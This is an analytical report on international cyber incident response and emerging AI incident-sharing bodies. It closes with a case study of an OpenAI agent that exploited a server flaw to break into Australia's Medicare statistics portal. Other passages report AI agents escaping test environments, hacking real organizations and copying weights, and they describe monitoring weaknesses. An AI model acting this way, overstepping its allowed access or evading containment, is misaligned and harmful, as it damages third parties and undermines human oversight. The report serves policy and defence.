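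Kaspersky, a Russian security company with customers around the world, protested on 28 March. In *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), its industrial security team argued that the suspension hurt the whole profession by calling "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. The team said it shared FIRST's principles and wanted to discuss the matter.

Kaspersky had a point, because criminals often rent servers in Russia and attack Russian victims too. A hospital whose attackers use a server in Moscow needs someone there who will respond to its request for help. But members had reason to worry about Russian teams seeing their messages. A Ukrainian team that posted indicators of an attack by Russian intelligence might have shown the attackers which of their tools it had found.

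Other Internet organizations faced the same choice, and their decisions depended largely on what they do. CENTR (2022), an association of European domain name registries, suspended the registry for .ru, the first time it had suspended a member. It said it had to protect an environment in which members share sensitive information. Ukraine also asked ICANN and RIPE NCC, which allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to cut off Russian networks. Both refused, according to the DNS Research Federation.

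| Organization | Main role | Decision in 2022 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Confidential exchange between response teams | Suspended Russian and Belarusian members | Sanctions, according to CovertAction Magazine |
| TF-CSIRT | Vetting of response teams | Suspended RU-CERT's accreditation | None in its public record |
| CENTR | Confidential exchange between registries | Suspended the .ru registry | Protecting a trusted environment |
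| ICANN | Coordination of domain names | Refused to cut Russia off | Neutrality |
| RIPE NCC | Allocation of Internet addresses | Refused to cut Russia off | A position similar to ICANN's |

Neutrality is harder for FIRST than for ICANN, because FIRST's members join to share confidential information with each other. ICANN can serve two countries at war without either having to share such information with the other.

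The suspensions do not seem to have weakened FIRST as an organization. It had 492 teams when it suspended Huawei, and SecurityBrief put the number above 820 in January 2026. But new members in other countries can't replace a contact in Russia.

### Whether people kept talking

Analysts who trust each other can still email each other after their teams lose membership, and they have good reason not to publicize it. There is little public evidence of how often this happened after 2022. Informal contact also carries legal risk, because sanctions can apply to individuals as well as organizations.

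An older case shows how sanctions can exclude the people who most need help. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. With a false certificate for Google, someone could read other people's Gmail. An Iranian user saw a browser warning and asked about it online. Germany's national team saw the post and alerted its Dutch counterpart, which worked with Google, Microsoft and others to contain the damage.

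Most of the victims were in Iran. Serge Droz, who chaired FIRST in 2020, said in a 2022 conference talk, *Global Incident Response*, that the Iranians were the only people left out of the response, because most Western security teams would have run into legal problems for talking to them. Droz was speaking from memory a decade later, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. When he told the same story at a UN meeting, he upset the Iranians by suggesting that their government was behind the attack, and the Americans by blaming their sanctions.

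### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required any company that provides network products there to report a security flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The company must also fix the flaw promptly and tell affected users what to do. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available. They also may not share details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organization except the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher can't ask a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC for help with it.

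The stated purpose of China's rule is to standardize how people find, report, fix and publish flaws, and to prevent security risks. This is reasonable, because a ministry that hears about a flaw early can press the maker to fix it and prepare to warn hospitals and power companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found, which are the most useful to a spy agency.

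An Alibaba engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, which the Chinese rules allow because Apache makes the software. If Alibaba had also told the ministry within the 48-hour deadline, officials would have known about the flaw by 26 November, two weeks before Apache released its fix. In December, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing threat information, Reuters reported. Alibaba said it had not realized at first how serious the flaw was.

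The penalty was mild, and its legal basis is debatable because the duty to report falls on a product's provider, and Log4j is Apache's product. But other Chinese companies could see that following the international custom of telling the maker first was not enough. The US Cyber Safety Review Board warned that the reporting rule could give China's government time to exploit flaws before anyone could fix them.

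There are three main pieces of evidence that reported flaws reach Chinese intelligence:

- Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the path of the reports in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They found that the ministry's platform shares them with China's national CERT and with a center that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.
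- The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that a flaw database run by the same intelligence ministry was usually faster than the US one, but slow to publish some serious flaws that Chinese hackers were using. In 2018 it reported that the database had since backdated many of those entries.
- Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that the new rule was a likely reason.

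The first is good evidence that the intelligence ministry has access. The second suggests the ministry has used its position to delay warnings, though it learned of those flaws before the 2021 rule. The third is weaker because hackers might have found more flaws for other reasons. None of the three traces a particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack.

Suspicion alone can reduce sharing. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches. In August 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies' Chinese customers may therefore get protection later. US agencies also keep flaws secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, but no general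 US law requires companies to report every new flaw they find to the government.

### National CERTs inside intelligence agencies

Russia's domestic intelligence agency, the FSB, set up the country's national center for coordinating computer incident response. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the center warned Russian organizations to expect more attacks, according to Interfax's *FSB warns of potential surge in cyberattacks on Russia*. It added that malware might later be spread from Russian networks to damage Russia's image abroad. Russian officials could use that prediction to dismiss evidence of real Russian attacks. A foreign team reading the warning would have trouble separating the technical advice from the politics.

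Private companies involved in incident response can also have ties to intelligence agencies. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, plays a key role in Russia's national response program and assists Russian intelligence, according to Brookings' *Russia's largest hacking conference reflects isolated cyber ecosystem*.

Western countries also combine cyber defense with intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Canada has a similar arrangement. This gives defenders access to secret information about attackers and to scarce specialists. Both centers cooperate closely with allies, so the arrangement doesn't prevent trust between friendly governments. It does more harm between rivals, because a rival's team has to assume that spies may read whatever it sends.

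AUSCERT warns that people may see a national CERT as an arm of state surveillance, which discourages companies and civil society from cooperating with it. AUSCERT has an interest in this argument, since its members fund it and it presents itself as the independent alternative. But *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a policy brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, reaches a similar conclusion. It draws on the views of 12 national teams, including those of Russia, Canada, Japan and Brazil, along with FIRST and two other international bodies. It lists close ties to the defense sector among the causes of distrust at home, and national security restrictions and foreign policy disputes among the causes of distrust abroad. It doesn't report how many teams raised each problem.

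UN member states have agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not harm the computer systems of another state's authorized response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. A UN group of government experts included it in a 2015 report as norm 13(k). The norm resembles the protection of medics in war, who must not fight if they want to be spared.

No court or inspector enforces the norm. Its scope is also uncertain because, as Dominioni and Hinkel point out, there is no universally agreed definition of a national team. A state that ordered its CERT to break into a foreign network would clearly violate the norm. It is less clear whether a CERT would violate it by passing a foreign team's report to an intelligence agency that later exploited the flaw.

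In 2021, a second group of UN experts urged governments to respect the teams' independence and keep politics out of their work. Dominioni and Hinkel recommend that states write the teams' neutral role into national policy and set up a channel between each national CERT and its foreign ministry. The channel would help with urgent requests from abroad, but it could also let diplomats decide which foreign victims get help.

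### One payer for the CVE program

Response teams in rival countries still use the same CVE identifiers. The American research organization Mitre runs the CVE program under a contract with CISA. On 15 April 2025 Mitre warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute.

For a day, it looked as if one agency's failure to renew a contract could stop a service that the whole world relied on, even though there was no political dispute over the identifiers themselves. Existing records would have stayed online, but the assignment of new identifiers would have slowed and perhaps stopped. MS-ISAC later lost most of its members, and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative lost most of its contractors, because they also depended on federal money.

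Several alternatives appeared within weeks. Some board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to end the program's reliance on a single government. Luxembourg's response team CIRCL started GCVE, a system in which approved organizations issue their own identifiers without waiting for a central body. ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database to the public in May 2025, though the NIS2 Directive had required the agency to build one before the crisis.

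Extra catalogs are a useful backup, but they could bring back the kind of confusion that surrounded the WANK worm. If three catalogs give one flaw three numbers, a hospital's software may count it three times or miss the fix. The European database and GCVE reduce this risk by linking their entries to CVE identifiers, which works only as long as the CVE program survives. The program was still running in late 2026. Shared funding from several governments and companies would protect the common numbering better than competing catalogs would.

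### Does technical cooperation outlast political conflict?

Before 2022, some evidence suggested that response teams could cooperate even when their governments were at odds. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint drill in 2004 despite their governments' disputes. Leonie Tanczer, Irina Brass and Madeline Carr interviewed members of response teams for *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (2018). They argued that the teams practiced a form of science diplomacy and could sometimes work around tensions that stopped politicians from cooperating. Like Slayton and Clarke's interviewees, these responders were describing their own profession, so they may have stressed its successes.

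The break with Russia was a harder test of cooperation. Besides the decisions by FIRST and TF-CSIRT, the United States left a joint working group on cybercrime in March 2022, according to a Russian official quoted in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. TASS is a state news agency, and the official blamed only Washington. In *The highs and lows*, Huizer acknowledged with regret that links between European and Russian research networks also suffered as the Europeans applied EU sanctions. The technical and diplomatic channels both closed within about five weeks of the invasion, so neither could replace the other.

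Russia has meanwhile looked elsewhere for partners. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Information Security Industry Expands International Footprint* describes the industry's growing business abroad and closer work with Belarus. Countries will probably split into two groups that share information well internally but poorly with each other.

Technical cooperation seems able to survive hostility between governments, but often not sanctions or war. The East Asian teams were free to meet in 2004, while Western teams in 2022 faced legal risks and had members under attack. Some contact remains. Russia's national team took part in Dominioni and Hinkel's research in summer 2025, but answering a UN institute's questions is much easier than helping a Ukrainian or American team during an attack.

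### The proposed US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). Later that month Axios reported that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

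Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Public accounts of the talks don't specify who would answer a message sent through the channel, what would count as an incident or how quickly each side would have to report one.

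A channel like this could be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese power company's network without being told to. Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. A quick message from Washington could explain that the agent had acted on its own and that the company was shutting it down. An incident response team couldn't give that assurance with the same authority, and a police contact point would have trouble giving it before anyone had established that a crime had occurred.

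The message would help only if Chinese officials believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message. Evidence such as the agent's logs would make it more credible but would also reveal how the company's systems work. Chinese officials would also have to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

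The power company's engineers would instead need the addresses the agent connected from, the flaw it used and the changes it made. The AI developer would have most of this, and response teams know how to turn it into a warning. If officials had to approve each detail, the warning could arrive after the agent had entered other networks. American officials might also hesitate to describe an unfixed flaw, since the warning could reach Chinese intelligence.

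Governments can make the technical route easier by stating in advance that sanctions and export rules don't forbid such warnings, but they can't create the working relationships between engineers in the two countries that would make the warnings fast and believable. Engineers build these relationships over years of working on smaller cases together, and the suspension of Huawei removed one place where they could do that.

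## Response teams and sharing centers built for AI

A national CERT that hears about an escaped AI agent can recognize the break-in, but it may have nobody who understands the agent. Universities, companies and governments have therefore started to build response teams and sharing centers for AI. Few were operating by December 2026, and those mostly deal with attacks on AI systems or with software flaws that AI finds, so a developer whose agent escapes has no obvious team to call.

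| Body | What it handles | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's AI response team | Flaws in AI systems used for defense and national security | Fully operational from October 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, among member companies | Signed by March 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | AI-related threats to critical infrastructure | In planning, February 2026 |
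| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, especially those that AI finds | Reporting tool launched, August 2026 |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal, August 2026 |
| White House task force | Federal work on AI security, including reporting standards | Setting deadlines for developers, December 2026 |

### Carnegie Mellon's AI response team

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, launched an AI security incident response team in August 2023. The team looks for flaws in AI systems that defense and national security organizations use, and helps fix them. These flaws include ordinary software bugs and weaknesses that let an attacker mislead a model. The team is structured like a traditional CSIRT, with machine learning specialists working alongside network engineers and threat researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share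 Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's lessons at a security conference in 2024, after just over six months of work. The main lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". The flaws occurred throughout AI systems, not only in the models, and existing cybersecurity procedures were mature enough to build on. For instance, code that runs on graphics chips can leak data from memory, a familiar kind of problem for a CERT. But the complexity of AI systems made it harder to judge how urgent a flaw was and find its cause, and good tools for finding flaws didn't exist yet. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

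These lessons predate the agent escapes of 2026. They apply better to a leaking chip than to an agent that breaks into a server unprompted, because repairing the server doesn't change how the agent behaves. The magazine's account doesn't give the number of incidents handled, so it is better evidence about how to organize such a team than about how well one works.

### What companies have agreed to share

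In January 2025, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. To prepare it, the collaborative ran two exercises in 2024, one at a Microsoft office in Virginia and one at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The second simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. The playbook explains what companies should report about attacks and flaws involving AI, and what CISA will do with the information. It gave an existing group a procedure for AI rather than creating a new organization. Six months later, the collaborative lost most of its contractors, so it may no longer have enough people to follow the procedure.

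The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced models. Because members share in confidence, outsiders can't tell how often they warn one another. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) credit the forum with some coordination among leading companies but see gaps in who takes part, how deeply it addresses security and how systematically members share information during operations.

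On 4 August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a broader exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, organizations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and anyone affected would receive timely notice. Reviewers would then examine everything that might have contributed, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge. The exchange could publish tests and detection rules for others to use, and no single vendor would control its findings. Its backers invited the public to help write the rules, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

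Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that coordinated disclosure doesn't suit AI agents. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to assign an identifier to. Its behavior can also vary between runs, leaving defenders no fixed signature to search for. Krell thinks reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to keep quiet because there is no victim to complain, so a voluntary exchange will probably receive few reports of them unless members get something useful in return.

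### A federal sharing center still in planning

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to spread warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

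On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity division, described the plan for the AI-ISAC as "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date. Officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The Pentagon had opened CERT/CC about five weeks after the Morris worm, but it could pay for a small team without needing rival companies to agree. The AI-ISAC was still only a plan when agents began breaking out of test environments that summer.

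### Gold Eagle and the flaws AI finds

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the White House cyber director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to bring AI developers together with companies that run essential services. The aim was to avoid duplicated work and share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems discover, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The White House launched the coordination group on 14 July as Gold Eagle.

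Gold Eagle collects findings from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it doesn't order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, officials hadn't named the agency that would run it or explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA wasn't named in accounts of the June order, but it launched the reporting tool with the Treasury in August. The tool identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether submissions are valid, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

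Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. Filtering out duplicates would save time for volunteers like those who maintain Log4j, but they would still have to write the fixes. Gold Eagle's published purpose is narrower than its place in AI policy suggests. It treats AI as a tool for finding flaws, so a developer whose agent had escaped would have reason to use it only if the agent had exploited a flaw that others needed to know about.

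### The White House task force and CISA's absence

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussions of the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

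The experts have a good argument, since CISA already runs reporting channels that water companies and hospitals know. But staff cuts have made it a weaker partner. In May, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on AI as it normally would, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Although CISA isn't on the task force, it still works on AI. It helped launch Gold Eagle's tool and co-wrote the October guidance on incidents that agents cause.

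The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI. Its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). This protected reporting would overlap with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

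On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company records its incidents, but companies would still need a channel for warning others.

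An August 2026 proposal would settle CISA's role by law, according to CyberScoop. It would designate AI as critical infrastructure, make CISA the lead agency and let its director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators to be designated critical infrastructure eventually. The designation could bring AI developers under CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, depending on how CISA writes the final rule.

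### What the October 2026 guidance recommends

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. The range is wide because the test environments lacked effective monitoring.

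The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices follow the stages of ordinary incident response: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop them quickly. Developers should also watch for ways an agent could copy its own model's weights or leave messages for other agents, and assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in these defenses.

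A developer also has to notice an escape before it can report one. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. They also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

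The last three practices concern reporting. Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and copies files from a software company abroad.

- **Coordinate with affected parties.** The software company urgently needs to know how the agent got in, which systems it reached and what it took. The developer can answer only if it kept the agent's logs, which is why an earlier practice covers collecting and retaining evidence. If the developer doesn't know whom to contact, the company's national CERT can pass the message on. Communication should also work in reverse, so the agencies recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an agent to its developer.
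- **Notify government.** In the United States, a report through CISA's official channels has the best legal protection under the 2015 Act, at least for the technical details of the break-in. A developer may also have to report under state or European law.
- **Share information publicly.** Other developers could check their own test environments for the same weakness. If the software company hasn't yet fixed the flaw the agent used, the developer can start with a restricted TLP label.

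These practices are voluntary, and companies' earlier conduct gives some reason to doubt that they will follow them. According to Constantin, OpenAI and other firms often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Slow detection may explain part of the delay, but a company also has an interest in finishing its own investigation before anyone else starts one.

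Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research organizations such as METR and Redwood Research to test models and respond to incidents, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. A good investigation probably needs both, because the research groups know how models behave and the response firms know how to trace an intruder through a network.

Users of AI are even less prepared. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* that 71% of organizations surveyed by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, had never run an exercise for an AI incident. In *Preparing for AI incidents*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that few organizations have updated their response plans for AI. He recommends starting with a free framework from the Coalition for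 Secure AI, an industry group.

### Legal deadlines for AI incidents

Three sets of rules make some reports compulsory. The details for the two states come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European deadlines come from the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
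|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
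| Recipient | The state's emergency services office | The state's financial services department | The European Commission's AI Office |

If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 of an incident that all three covered, and no one was in imminent danger, its report would be due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. In Europe, the deadline would be 3 March if the incident had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 6 March for a serious cybersecurity breach, 11 March for a death and 16 March for most other serious harm. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's.

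The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines, because they would leave most near misses unreported. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If the agent from the earlier example copied files without hurting anyone, California would probably require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

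Like reports under CIRCIA, these reports go to governments and don't automatically reach the developers who could face the next incident. California's 15-day deadline would also be too long for warning the owner of a server that an AI agent had just entered.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, comes closer to what developers need. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China didn't sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the four companies Johnson names in connection with the summer's escapes.

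### How experts ranked incident sharing

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks incident sharing as the second most important measure for making AI more secure, after a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Gekker and colleagues interviewed senior experts to collect ideas. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the ideas at a workshop, and seven more experts rated how hard each would be to carry out.

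A measure's importance is its average score. Its cost-effectiveness also depends on the effort required and how much others are already doing. Incident sharing ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, probably because rival companies and governments would have to agree on the rules. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third, though they weren't in the top ten for importance. A company can write and test a playbook mostly on its own, so playbooks are a sensible place to start.

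The sample is small, and the organizers chose whom to invite. Several of the report's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. One of these companies, Irregular, sells tests in which experts attack AI systems, and standards for such tests ranked second in cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research organization where other authors work, had independent reviewers look for this kind of bias. The ranking of incident sharing is less suspect, because that service is not the main business of either company with a declared conflict. Still, the ranking reflects what about 20 specialists believe and doesn't measure how many incidents a sharing center would prevent.

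### A new center or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing center, opposes a separate AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malware. Members need to see all the threats to their industry, and existing centers already discuss attacks that use AI. The government can share any warnings about such attacks through those centers now.

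IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but it is largely right about criminals who use AI. A bank that receives a convincing voice call faking its chief executive needs to warn other banks, and it can do so through FS-ISAC. The argument is weaker for stolen model weights or an agent that escapes from a test. Gekker and colleagues point out that a handful of developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and have few channels for sharing it with each other or with the companies that use their models. Analysts may need to understand both machine learning and security, and a warning can become outdated within months as models change.

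Removing names from reports would protect members less in a center with so few developers. An anonymous report from a bank could have come from any of thousands of members, but if a center has six developers, the other five can often guess who sent a report. Such a center would have to depend more on legal protection and on rules against using reports for competitive advantage.

The two positions can be combined. Developers could exchange details of agents' behavior in a small group with its own analysts, then send practical warnings through the ISACs that hospitals, banks and utilities already use. Gekker and colleagues also recommend extending existing formats such as STIX, so that members' software could read the warnings.

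### Voluntary sharing or a 24-hour duty

SAFE's backers want shared learning without blame or enforcement. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes nearly the opposite approach, modeled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakened one of the claims. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If someone like that used the model to find a serious flaw, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, even if no attack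 followed.

The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model. It could also require every relevant developer to improve its security, so competitors would apply the lessons from one company's incident without having to join a sharing center.

Ortega's definition is useful because it captures near misses and changes with each model. But developers write their own cases, so they could reduce the number of reportable events by making vague claims. The agency would need the power to reject weak cases. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, while many of the 2026 escapes happened during testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and those escapes are a strong reason to require them to do so.

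Automated Indicator Sharing has too few contributors, which supports making companies legally responsible for reporting serious incidents. But a reporting deadline can't make people candid. Companies that expect punishment may report only the minimum after legal review, while engineers who trust each other may discuss a doubtful case the same day. Requiring a short notice to government, followed by confidential discussion among developers, would preserve some of the benefits of both approaches. Ortega's 24-hour deadline is realistic for a first notice, since European companies already have to meet the same deadline for serious cyber incidents.

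### Attacks on AI or AI that misbehaves

Carnegie Mellon's team and the planned AI-ISAC focus on security threats. This narrow focus lets them use existing security expertise, and most of their reports would fit existing information-sharing laws. Others want to cover AI that causes harm without an attacker. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency plans for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with potentially catastrophic results.

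Ordinary response plans may not be enough for AI systems, according to Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute. Responders often can't observe why an AI system made a decision and may be unable to control its abnormal behavior. If they can't tell how far a problem extends, they may shut down far more than necessary. The institute's framework therefore includes assessing in advance whether operators can see what a system is doing and contain it. For example, a hospital that could disable one faulty agent wouldn't have to turn off every AI tool its doctors use.

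US officials have also moved toward the wider scope. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the resulting report covers misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

The wider scope is better suited to the first hours of an incident, when a company that finds an AI agent in its network may not know whether the agent acted on its own, an attacker hijacked it or its operator sent it. If a center accepted only reports of attacks, the company would have to find that out before asking for help. A center could accept every report and then decide which specialists should handle it, but its members would need broader legal protection than the 2015 Act gives.

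## One AI incident compared with the cyber response system

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. The agent got in through an ordinary web server flaw, so the case should suit the cyber response system better than most AI incidents would. Even so, much of the system went unused. Nobody is known to have noticed the break-in for weeks, and OpenAI then reported it as a software flaw.

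### Who knew what, and when

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

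OpenAI later explained the method in an e-mail. The agent had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the portal's public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that officials believed no personal information was involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government hasn't published its own findings, so outsiders can't check these claims.

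The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. The table divides up the delay.

| Period | Days | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team hasn't yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knows but hasn't told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia has OpenAI's e-mail, but the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator don't know |
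| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government's leaders know, but the public doesn't |

OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of "billions" of past runs. It had documented the case by 12 August but may have found it earlier. If so, the first delay was shorter and the second longer.

The second delay may have occurred partly because OpenAI considered the Medicare breach one of its less serious incidents. In early September the company said it was still notifying those its models had affected "in less significant ways", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Its executives were also busy with the fallout from a larger breach, at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

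The e-mail reached Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 am on Thursday, 10 September. Staff are supposed to check the inbox daily, but they found the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

Auditors had already called Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" in 2024, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations from that audit, according to the national audit office, ANAO.

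### What Australia did next

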